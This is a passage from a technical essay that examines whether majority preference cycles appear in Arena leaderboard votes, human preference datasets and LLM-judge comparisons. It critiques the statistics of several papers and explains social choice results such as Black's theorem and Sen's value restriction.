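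The way Inclusion Arena records votes may also make its data look more transitive than its users' preferences. When a round shows three responses, the user picks one winner, and the platform records a win over each of the other two models but no result between the losers. Suppose the same three models always appear together, and users pick A, B and C a total of n_A, n_B and n_C times. A's record against B is then n_A wins to n_B, so the log-odds are ln n_A − ln n_B. The same holds for the other pairs, so the recorded votes fit Bradley–Terry exactly, whatever the users prefer. If the users were Condorcet's three equal groups, each group would pick its own favourite, and every pair of models would have an even record instead of forming a cycle. The effect is weaker when the third model varies from round to round, and it doesn't occur in rounds with only two responses.

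The two datasets also differ in other ways, including the models, the range of the models' abilities and the kinds of conversation. The comparison may show that a single score fits Inclusion Arena better, but it does not show that Chatbot Arena votes contain a cycle.

### First place

The evidence is clearer about whether Arena has a model that no other model beats. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the maximal lottery from pooled LMArena votes. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over models that no single model beats on average. For example, in a three-way cycle with equal majorities, it gives each model a probability of one third. On the LMArena votes, it gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means no other model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on average.

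A lottery that always picks the same model is maximal only if no other model beats that model by majority. Every model in a majority cycle loses to another, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was not part of any cycle in these votes. It may not have beaten every other model, because the method counts a pair that never met as a tie.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined Arena data on text, image generation, vision and search. All four datasets had a Condorcet winner, as nearly all elections do.

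These results do not show whether there are majority cycles among the models below first place. If one model beats 50 others, those 50 form 19,600 triples, and the maximal lottery would be the same whether none of the triples were cyclic or thousands were.

Khalaf and colleagues also found that majorities can reverse between languages. They grouped the votes by prompt language and calculated how often two randomly chosen groups favoured different models in the same pair. The rate was between 42% and 47% for the five pairs with the most disagreement. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking on non-English prompts than in the overall ranking. A cycle caused by pooling would need such reversals. But these are the most extreme pairs, and if two models were equally good in every language, the groups would disagree about half the time by chance. The paper's three-model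 cycle for Spanish prompts is an invented example.

Removing a few votes can change which model ranks first, even when there is no cycle. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick found that removing a small number of votes can change the order of the leading models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* reports that the rankings were unreliable when less than 5% of the votes were dropped. This is unsurprising when majorities are narrow. If A leads B by 510 votes to 490, removing 20 of A's votes, or 2% of the total, produces a tie, whether or not the leaderboard is transitive.

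### Votes in 116 languages

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, by Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, argues that a single Arena ranking hides strong disagreement between groups of users. It covers 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties among 52 models, on prompts in 116 languages. The paper doesn't count cycles, but cycles can arise when groups rank models differently.

Moondra and colleagues report that many votes cancel out, with a vote for A over B offset by one for B over A. They give the share as nearly two-thirds of decisive votes in the abstract and 72.28% in the introduction, so the two figures can't both describe the same votes.

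Both figures measure only how close the contests were. If 100 votes split 64 to 36, the 36 votes for the loser cancel 36 of the winner's, so 72% of the votes cancel. A figure of 72.28% therefore means the average majority was about 64%, and a figure of two-thirds would mean it was about 67%. Neither figure shows that groups of users disagree. If everyone had the same tastes and two models were equally good, nearly all the votes between them would cancel.

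The abstract also describes the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, with win rates of at most 53%. That figure is based on ratings from the Arena website, where 50 points separated first place from 50th in May 2026. On the Elo scale, that gap gives a win rate of 57%. Moondra and colleagues state the usual definition of the scale, but their conversion table uses a different formula, in which 400 points mean odds of 2.7 to one instead of ten to one.

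The paper's own ranking has much larger gaps. The first-place model is 268 points above the 50th, which gives it an expected win rate of 82% by the paper's stated definition or 66% by its table. Two models with a win rate near 50% can still be statistically distinguished, since about 1,100 votes are enough to tell a true win rate of 53% from a tie.

They fitted separate Bradley–Terry scores to 388 groups of votes, defined by language, language family, type of task, or a combination of these. Their main evidence for disagreement is that the gap between the highest and lowest scores was far larger in the language groups than in the global ranking, by two orders of magnitude according to the abstract. The group rankings also gave higher probabilities to the observed winners. Some models' ranks changed greatly between groups. Grok 4 was third overall but last of 52 on prompts in Afro-Asiatic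 languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

Small samples could produce much of this spread. A group needed only 50 votes to be included, which gives each of the 52 models about two appearances. If every vote were a coin toss, half the models that appeared twice would win both or lose both. Bradley–Terry has no finite best-fitting score for a model that has won or lost every battle, so its fitted score depends on where the software stops. The problem is milder in larger groups, but with 1,000 votes among 52 equally good models, chance errors would still spread the scores over roughly 250 points, compared with 277 for the whole global ranking.

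The higher probabilities for observed winners are also hard to interpret, because Moondra and colleagues evaluated each group's ranking on the votes they had used to fit it. A Bradley–Terry model with 51 free scores can fit 50 votes very closely without predicting the next one. The researchers acknowledge that some groups lack the comparisons for a meaningful order. Among Italian creative writing prompts, for instance, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental Nova model. Bradley–Terry ranked all four, even though no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

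As a control, Moondra and colleagues also fitted rankings to random groups of votes, and the language groups had much larger spreads. This would be good evidence of real differences between languages if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but if they were larger, the difference in spread would mostly reflect sample size.

Moondra and colleagues also conclude that most users belong to one of five preference clusters, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They chose five of their rankings that together "cover" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote is covered if at least one of the rankings gives its winner a probability that meets a set threshold. Five random rankings would cover about as many votes if their scores were spread widely enough to make every prediction nearly certain. Each would rank the winner of a given vote above the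 loser half the time, so the chance that at least one did so is 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97%. For one typical threshold, the chosen rankings came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese maths prompts, Arabic coding prompts and Romanian prompts that needed specialist knowledge. Narrow groups like these are the most likely to have exaggerated scores.

There is better evidence that the best choice of model varies somewhat with language. Khalaf and colleagues chose lotteries to protect whichever language group each lottery served worst, then tested them on the 20% of votes they had held back. On those votes, the worst-served group did better than under the ordinary maximal lottery, so overfitting cannot explain the improvement. The result does not suggest that rankings differ as much as the spread of scores in small groups implies.

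### Looking for cycles directly

Lanctot and colleagues found a majority cycle in an early release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models. In that sample, gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which beat ChatGLM-6B, which beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy. They found it with a method that ranks models by computing a maximal lottery, removing the models it selects, and repeating. The cycle is weak evidence about voters in general because chance could easily have produced it. Twenty models form 1,140 triples, and the release averages only about 170 conversations per pair, including ties.

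*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tests how often a leaderboard keeps three models in order when the first beats the second by majority and the second beats the third. On Chatbot Arena data, Bradley–Terry scores kept the order in 77.29% of cases, and Elo ratings updated after each battle kept it in 68.24%. Cycles would cause some of the failures, but fitted scores can also put two models in the wrong order when the majorities are perfectly transitive, so the failure rate is not a cycle rate. It also varies with the scoring method, whereas the number of cycles in the votes does not.

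Cycles in a public release would be easy to count but much harder to confirm. For each dataset, the table shows how large all three majorities would have to be to pass the 5% test for a cycle, assuming the triple was chosen in advance and its pairs have the average number of votes.

| Decisive votes | Models | Average votes per pair | Smallest majority that could confirm a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
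| 55k release, all pairs (about 39,700) | 64 | 20 | 68% |
| 55k release, Xing's 74 pairs (15,001) | 32 | 203 | 56% |
| 140k release (89,193) | 52 | 67 | 60% |
| Release with 129 models (1,093,875) | 129 | 132 | 57% |

A mix of consistent rankings cannot produce a cycle in which all three majorities exceed 67%, so a cycle that arose from such a mix could not be confirmed in a typical triple in the 55k release. In the 140k release, only a very strong cycle could be confirmed. Searching every triple would raise the threshold further.

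Evidence for an order is missing as well. Toyoda applied the test that can confirm one only to simulated comparisons.

The best place to look for cycles is among the pairs with the most votes. With 2,000 votes on each pair, majorities of 52% would confirm a cycle among three models chosen in advance. The pairs that Wang and colleagues kept for their plot all have more than 2,000 votes, so an analyst could test for a cycle directly wherever three of those pairs cover the same three models.

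## What preference datasets and LLM judges show

Arena votes can reveal majority cycles among models. Reward models score individual responses, so the cycles relevant to them are among responses to the same prompt. Few public datasets of human judgments could reveal such a cycle. Researchers have mostly tested LLM judges instead, which are language models that choose the better of two responses in place of a person. A cycle in an LLM judge's choices differs from a majority cycle because it is an inconsistency within one judge.

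### What a dataset needs

A dataset can reveal a majority cycle among responses only if it has at least three responses to one prompt and several people's judgments on every pair. Four responses form six pairs, so five judgments per pair would require 30 judgments for one prompt. Developers have little reason to pay for this, because they can also train a reward model on 30 prompts with one judgment each.

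Even five judgments per pair would rarely be enough to confirm a cycle. The strongest cycle that a mix of consistent rankings can produce has win rates of two thirds on all three pairs. If a sample showed exactly those rates, an analyst would need 30 separate judgments on each pair to confirm the cycle at the 5% level. A dataset with fewer judgments per pair could still show how common cycles are overall, if the analyst counted them across thousands of prompts and subtracted the number expected by chance.

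Well-known public datasets each lack something needed to detect majority cycles. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt. In MultiPref, four people judge each pair, but there are only about two pairs per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses, so each set of responses usually has a single judge. Community Alignment has four responses per prompt and, for some prompts, many judges, but each judge picks only a favourite. Counting each pick as a win over the other three responses would produce data that fit the Bradley–Terry model whatever the judges prefer, as with the three-way rounds on Inclusion Arena.

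Ratings and full rankings cannot show a cycle within one person's judgments. If someone rates A above B and B above C, A's number is automatically higher than C's, even if the person would have chosen C over A in a direct comparison. Ratings from several people can still reveal a majority cycle, as in this example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Second rater | 1 | 5 | 3 |
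| Third rater | 3 | 1 | 5 |

These are Condorcet's three rankings, so the majorities form a cycle. All three responses have an average rating of 3, so the cycle would not be visible in a dataset that contained only the averages.

Some labels that look like pairwise choices come from a score. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Nearly all must come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, because the other two sources contain only about 50,000 items together. In SHP-2, a reply counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. These labels cannot form a cycle, because the score would have to fall at every step and yet return to its starting value.

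### Cycles built from ratings

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated several responses to each prompt on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They selected sets of three responses that form a cycle if the criterion changes from pair to pair. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. They then labelled the preferred response in each pair using that pair's criterion. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each based on a different combination of criteria.

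Such cycles are easy to find. In the example, honesty alone gives the order C, A, B, so the cycle only requires B to be more helpful than C. If honesty and helpfulness were unrelated and there were no ties, the least honest of three responses would be more helpful than the most honest in half of cases. By comparison, three people who rank three responses at random produce a majority cycle only 5.6% of the time. The constructed datasets therefore don't show how often cycles occur naturally.

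They serve their purpose, which was to test a preference model that can represent cycles. That model labelled every pair correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models were right on 50% to 63% of pairs. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, and such scores can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 67%.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that cycles can occur when the criteria stay the same, and they give two examples from UltraFeedback. They describe what some evaluators might prefer but did not measure anyone's preferences. The ratings form no cycle in either example, whether one adds them up or counts the criteria on which each response is better. One of the proposed cycles, about the history of an arts centre in Mississippi, requires people to prefer response B to response C, although C has higher ratings on three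 of the four criteria.

How often human majorities form a cycle among responses to one prompt therefore seems to be unknown.

### Cycles in one judge's choices

The AlpacaEval benchmark ranks models by how often an LLM judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the judge's choices are transitive, using GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. LLM judges often favour a response because it comes first or second. To reduce this position bias, Xu and colleagues presented each pair twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities, treating an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

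Xu and colleagues' main figures include many patterns that are not cycles. For example, they call a result non-transitive if a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. This can easily happen in ordered data, when two differences are too small to notice separately but large enough to notice together. They also give results without the tie rule, which count only cycles. The table shows both sets of results for four sets of three models, as shares of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

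| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so both judges produced few by comparison. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, is less transitive, but this is clear only when ties are counted. In two of the four sets, it had fewer actual cycles than GPT-4 Turbo. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three choices depended on the order of the responses, and averaging over both orders turned many of those choices into near-ties.

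Position bias also accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's cycles. In 22 of its 23 cycles with the three closely matched models, at least one choice depended on the order of the responses. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's own criteria can also cause cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, when responses are similar in quality. For these models, the only evidence for that explanation is the remaining cycle, one case among the 217 instructions on which order made no difference.

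Changing the judge's instructions did not reduce the number of cycles. Adding a checklist of criteria left it at 23. Asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing made it less sensitive to position but raised the number of cycles to 47.

Cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared whole models by averaging over all the instructions. They ran all 190 pairings of 20 models and found no cycle among the 1,140 triples. When they used one randomly selected judgment per comparison instead of the average of four, at least one cycle appeared, among Qwen1.5 72B, Yi 34B and Claude 3 Opus.

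The ranking still depended heavily on the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, any two of the resulting rankings placed only 61% of models in the same position on average. Rankings can change with the baseline even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. With C as the baseline, B scores 80% and A scores 60%, so B ranks above A even though A usually beats B. If one score per model and a single link function described the win rates, every baseline would give the same order, apart from ties and sampling noise.

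Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into scores. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena's, after correcting for response length. Their correlations imply that the two rankings ordered 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently, compared with 17 for the ordinary AlpacaEval ranking. The round-robin used ten times as many comparisons, so the extra data may explain the improvement. A version with fewer comparisons matches each new model mainly with models of similar strength. It needs about five opponents to place a model on a leaderboard of 20, and it performed almost as well.

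Jahan and colleagues found higher cycle rates when they had LLM judges compare answers from their dataset. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not test the human labels for cycles.

These percentages may not apply to all triples. Jahan and colleagues call a triple "not testable" when the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, as when B beats both A and C. If they left such triples out of the total, the rates among all triples would be lower by roughly one third to two thirds, depending on which ones they excluded. They also don't say how many triples they tested.

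Position bias may again partly explain the cycles. Swapping the two answers changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, Llama's by 1.7 and Gemini's by 2.0, and their cycle rates rank in the same order. Three judges are too few to establish a connection, but the pattern fits the AlpacaEval results.

An LLM judge that scores each response separately cannot produce a cycle, for the same reason that a human rater cannot. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) found that separate scores were also harder to manipulate. They rewrote the response that a judge had rejected so that it sounded more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. In another test, which used responses of equal quality, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time and pairwise judgments 2% to 7%.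 Ties were correct in that test, but a judge that ties so often may also miss small differences that matter.

### Few cycles do not mean accurate rankings

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate a judge's consistency within one set of comparisons from the stability of its rankings between runs. They measure the first with Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency:

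1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number of cyclic triples)

A judge with no cycles scores 1. In a large set of items, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cyclic, so the coefficient is roughly 1 − 4r, where r is the share of cyclic triples. For example, if 5% of triples are cyclic, the coefficient is about 0.8.

A judge could score 1 and still be useless if it picked a random ranking at the start of each run and answered every question from that ranking. It would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated from run to run. Another judge might give the same cyclic answers every time and so produce the same ranking in every run.

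In simulations with a known true order, Pokharel and colleagues found that judges with fewer cycles produced more accurate rankings. But the simulated choices came from a Bradley–Terry model, so noise was the only source of cycles. Rankings were also more consistent between runs when there were more items. At a coefficient of 0.5, the correlation between rankings from two independent runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100, because each item took part in more comparisons.

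They then had three small LLMs decide which people should get priority for housing or emergency care. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most cycles on three of them, but its rankings were the most stable between runs on all four. These experiments measured agreement between runs, not accuracy, so they don't show which model ranked people best.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of people grew, whereas it fell quickly in their simulations. They take this as a sign that LLM judges behave differently from the simulated ones, but they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from comparisons they had already collected. A random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, so the share would have stayed roughly constant with any judge. In the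 simulations, the share fell because each additional item widened the range of quality, which made most comparisons easier.

### Several orderings in one model

An LLM can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that these answers come from several rankings, each consistent. This explanation has the same structure as Condorcet's example, with one model's rankings in place of the voters' rankings.

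Seven open-weight models each did four tasks. They chose the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier of two jokes, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs many times, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

To measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity, Chawla and colleagues sort the items by average win rate and take every triple A, B, C in that order. Writing p_AB for A's win rate against B, the violation is

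max(0, max(p_AB, p_BC) − p_AC)

They average this over all triples. Like the cyclic component, this measure does not reliably indicate majority cycles. The ordered example with win rates of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60 scores 0.20, while a cycle of three 52% majorities scores only 0.04.

Sampling noise alone produces some violations, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how large the average violation would be if a single score explained each model's choices. They fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability, allowing any shape that never falls as the gap grows, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it. The real violations were significantly larger for all 28 combinations of model and task, even when each prompt wording and order of presentation was analysed separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.092, for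 OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, whatever form the noise takes. That is slightly too strong, because their test uses gaps in average win rate to approximate gaps in score, which works best when the scores are close together. They don't report how many of the violations are majority cycles, but there is at least one, in which GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

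In their mixture model, an LLM answers each question by first selecting one of up to five orderings at random. Ordering k has probability π_k and its own set of Bradley–Terry scores. With probability α_k, the model then ignores the scores and tosses a coin. The chance that it chooses A over B is therefore

sum over k of π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × BT_k(A over B)]

where BT_k is the Bradley–Terry probability under ordering k.

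Chawla and colleagues summarise each fit by an effective number of orderings. It is 2 for two equally likely orderings and about 1.4 for two with probabilities of 90% and 10%. To check for overfitting, they held out all comparisons for each fifth of the pairs in turn and predicted them from a model fitted to the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

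However, the mixture does not explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations, it reduced to a single ordering, but the choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity. Some of those violations were among the largest, as these examples show.

| Model and task | Typical excess violation | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 0.078 | 4.9 |
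| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, jokes | 0.012 | 2.0 |

Chawla and colleagues do not report whether the choices satisfy the triangle inequality. Their mixture model must satisfy it, because randomly drawn rankings can produce both Bradley–Terry choices and coin tosses. If an LLM's win rates violated the inequality by more than sampling noise allows, no mixture of rankings could explain them, however many it included.

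When a model produces several orderings, they do not always represent different values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to persistent confusion about particular items.

They also fitted the mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. The items were types of pedestrian, such as a child or an executive, some of them crossing legally and others illegally. The fit gave three orderings:

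| Share of comparisons | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 59% | Spares children and pregnant women, sacrifices executives and criminals |
| 26% | Spares doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women |
| 15% | Unrelated to the first pattern |

The shares are percentages of comparisons, not people, because the model assigns each choice to an ordering separately, without tracking who made it. One person's choices could fall under all three orderings.

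The fit suggests real disagreement, but it does not imply a majority cycle. The first ordering accounts for more than half the comparisons, so if everyone followed these orderings without error, the majority would always match the first and would be transitive. A cycle could arise only where choices under the first ordering are noisy enough for choices under the other two to change the majority. Chawla and colleagues report their violation measure only for LLMs, so their results don't show whether the human choices contain any cycles.

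## What a cycle shows about a single axis of disagreement

People can disagree sharply about AI responses without their majorities forming a cycle. Under certain conditions, a cycle is impossible if they disagree only along one line, such as how long an answer should be, so a cycle would prove that they disagree about more than one thing. Arena votes do not meet those conditions.

### Two meanings of "one axis"

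"One axis" can mean that all readers share a single order of quality. After careful thought, they would all rank A above B and B above C, and their votes differ only because of mistakes, haste or chance. If each reader is more likely than not to choose the better item in every pair, the majorities follow the shared order.

A single axis of disagreement can also mean that the items lie along a line and each person has a favourite place on it, which may differ from person to person. Their preferences are single-peaked if each person likes items less as the items get further from that favourite in either direction. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) note in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that it would be surprising if a politician whose favourite income tax rate was 20% preferred 70% to 40%. Duncan Black, the economist who introduced the condition in 1948, expected it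 to hold for numerical quantities. Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, mentions the legal school-leaving age as one case.

The length of an answer is also a numerical quantity. With a short, a medium and a long answer, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks medium last. This allows four of the six possible rankings. The same test works for longer lines: among any three items, nobody may rank the middle one last. Suppose 100 people have these preferences:

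| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Short | Medium | Long |
| 25 | Medium | Long | Short |
| 35 | Long | Medium | Short |

Medium beats short by 60 to 40 and long by 65 to 35, and long beats short by 60 to 40. The majority order is therefore medium, long, short, with short last even though it has the most first choices. There is no cycle, even though 40 people rank the three lengths in exactly the opposite order from another 35.

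A single score fitted to these votes would also give the order medium, long, short. This order reflects popularity and does not show the order along the line, which runs from short through medium to long.

The votes also do not fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Medium beats long with 65% of the vote but beats short with only 60%, although long beats short, so strong stochastic transitivity fails. The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.62 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.62, whereas Bradley–Terry requires zero. Disagreement along a single axis can therefore produce a cyclic component, so finding such a component is no evidence that people disagree along several axes.

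### Why one line rules out a cycle

Single-peaked rankings always give transitive majorities, apart from complications with exact ties (Black's theorem). If the 100 people line up by their favourite answer, from short to long, the 50th and 51st both favour medium. More than half therefore favour short or medium, and all of them prefer medium to long. More than half also favour medium or long, and all of them prefer medium to short. Medium therefore beats both. In general, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other item.

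There can't be a cycle anywhere else in the order either. Suppose three items formed one, and let M be the item that lies between the other two on the line. One of the other two, X, beats M, and the third, Y, beats X. More than half the voters prefer X to M, and more than half prefer Y to X, so at least one voter holds both preferences. That voter ranks Y first, X second and M last, but single-peaked preferences do not allow a voter to rank the middle item last.

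The majority order can differ from every voter's ranking. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank four items as ABCD, BCDA and CBAD. All three rankings fit the line ABCD, but the majority order is BCAD, which doesn't match any voter's ranking.

Exact ties can break weak stochastic transitivity even when every ranking fits a single line. If two voters rank B, A, C and two rank C, B, A, both rankings fit the line A, B, C. A ties with C and C ties with B, but all four voters prefer B to A. This is not a majority cycle, because two of the three contests have no winner.

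### From a cycle to "no single axis"

Black's theorem implies that if there is a majority cycle, the voters' rankings do not all fit one line. But the theorem applies to complete rankings of the same items by the same people, so an analyst who has only a table of win rates must make several assumptions before using it.

One assumption is that each person has a fixed ranking and votes by it. The two opposed groups with uneven attention, described earlier, don't meet this assumption. Their votes form a cycle even though both groups' rankings fit a line with B in the middle.

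Ties, which are common in Arena votes, can have the same effect. Suppose four people like the long answer best and see no difference between short and medium. Three people rank medium, short, long. Two like the short answer best and see no difference between medium and long. Everyone's preferences fit the line from short to long. But if ties are left out, medium beats short by 3 to 2, short beats long by 5 to 4, and long beats medium by 4 to 3. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) shows that such cycles are possible whenever people may leave their lower choices unranked.

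The inference also needs the same mix of people to judge every pair. In the example with 100 people, suppose that only those who favour short compare short with medium, only those who favour medium compare medium with long, and only those who favour long compare long with short. Each group's favourite wins, which produces a cycle. Different people can judge different pairs if each pair gets a random sample of the same population. Arena visitors do not choose which models they see, which helps keep the mix similar across pairs. But models join and leave at different times, so the mix may still differ from one pair to another.

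The cycle must also be too strong to be sampling noise, and no one has confirmed such a cycle in Arena votes. Using 1.8 million votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* adds some indirect evidence against strong, widespread cycles. Statistical models that can represent cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than models that cannot.

Arena data most seriously violate the assumption that everyone judges the same items. The table of win rates pools votes on thousands of different prompts. A model that gives the shortest answer to one prompt may give the longest to another, so it has no fixed position on an axis of length. As the example of code, writing and translation showed, three models can form a cycle even when all users agree about every prompt, so a cycle does not by itself show that users disagree along more than one axis.

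An experiment in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* suggests that pooling prompts changes the pattern of choices. LLM judges chose the best of three answers, one of which came from a near-copy of another model in the set. If each model had one fixed score, the near-copy would take votes from both rivals in proportion to their popularity. When votes were pooled over prompts, it took them mostly from the model it resembled. Within individual prompts, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. Related models also tended to do well or badly on the same prompts, so part of the pooled effect may come from the prompts and not from how any judge compares answers.

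If all the assumptions hold and the cycle is real, at least one person must hold each of Condorcet's three rankings. Every item in the cycle is then somebody's first choice, somebody's second and somebody's last, so the items cannot be arranged on a single line that fits everyone's rankings.

A single axis can still fit almost every voter when majority preferences form a cycle. Feld and Grofman (1986) give an example in *Partial single-peakedness* that works for any odd number of voters. In a version with 101 voters, 50 rank the options A > B > C, 50 rank them B > C > A, and one ranks them C > A > B. A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. An axis with the options in the order A, B, C fits every voter except the last.

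The larger the majorities in a cycle, the more people must fail to fit a given line. If every link in the cycle has a win rate of at least w, any two of the majorities share at least 2w − 1 of the voters. Whichever item is placed in the middle of the line, at least that many people rank it last and so do not fit. With 60% majorities, every possible line leaves out at least 20% of people, but with 52% majorities the guaranteed share is only 4%. Most plausible cycles among closely matched models would be of this weaker kind, so a single axis could still describe nearly everyone.

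### No cycle does not mean one axis

The absence of a cycle does not show that voters disagree along a single axis, even when every voter's full ranking is known. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B. A beats B by 4 to 1, B beats C by 4 to 1, and A beats C by 3 to 2, so there is no cycle. If these preferences were single-peaked along a line, no voter would rank the middle item last. But each of the three items is some voter's last choice, so the preferences are not single-peaked on any line.

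If one of the three voters who rank A, B, C switches to B, C, A, the majorities form a cycle: A beats B 3 to 2, B beats C 4 to 1, and C beats A 3 to 2. The same three rankings are present before and after the switch, so whether there is a cycle depends on how many voters hold each one.

Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, found a broader condition that rules out cycles, now called value restriction. Every set of three items must include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because nobody ranks the compromise last. A set containing a vague half-answer might meet it because nobody ranks that answer first, and a set containing a joke might meet it because every reader ranks the joke either first or last.

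*A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) explains why this works. A cycle can occur only if each of Condorcet's three rankings, or each of the three opposite rankings, is held by at least one voter. Within each set of three, every item appears once in every position. If no voter puts a particular item in a particular position, each set is missing at least one ranking, so neither cycle can occur.

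Value restriction is more permissive than single-peakedness. According to Elkind and colleagues, a group of people can hold up to 45 of the 720 possible rankings of six items and still satisfy it, compared with 32 for single-peaked preferences on one line. They also show that no broader condition of this type can rule out cycles, because if people may choose freely from a set of rankings that is not value-restricted, some odd number of them could produce a cycle.

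The five voters above violate value restriction, but their majority preferences contain no cycle. Value restriction doesn't depend on how many people hold each ranking, and here three of the five voters hold the same one, which is enough to prevent a cycle.

A single axis of disagreement can also order the people instead of the items. Suppose a beginner ranks A, B, C, a more experienced user ranks C, A, B, and an expert ranks C, B, A. As experience increases, the preference within each pair changes at most once. This pattern, called single-crossing, also rules out cycles. With an odd number of voters, the majority order is always the middle person's ranking, which here is C, A, B. Yet the preferences are not single-peaked, because each item is someone's last choice. An analyst who tested only for an ordering of the items would miss that experience explains all the disagreement.

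Political scientist Richard Niemi studied what happens when only some voters' rankings are single-peaked on a common line. Feld and Grofman describe his 1969 simulations, in which voters ranked three items at random. Majorities were transitive more often when a larger share of voters had single-peaked rankings. For any fixed share, the chance of transitive majorities also rose towards one as the number of voters grew.

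Feld and Grofman explain this by noting that opposite rankings nearly cancel out in a large population of random voters, so the few remaining votes decide the result. A small group with coherent preferences can then determine every majority. Among 9,000 random voters, chance typically gives one item a lead of about 95 votes over another. If another 1,000 people have single-peaked preferences and split 70 to 30 on each pair, their lead of 400 votes will almost always outweigh that. The majorities will then be transitive even though the other 90% of voters have no common axis.

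This depends on the other voters being close to random. Feld and Grofman warn that several coherent groups, each with its own line, could still produce a cycle. Users who speak different languages or do different kinds of work might form such groups.

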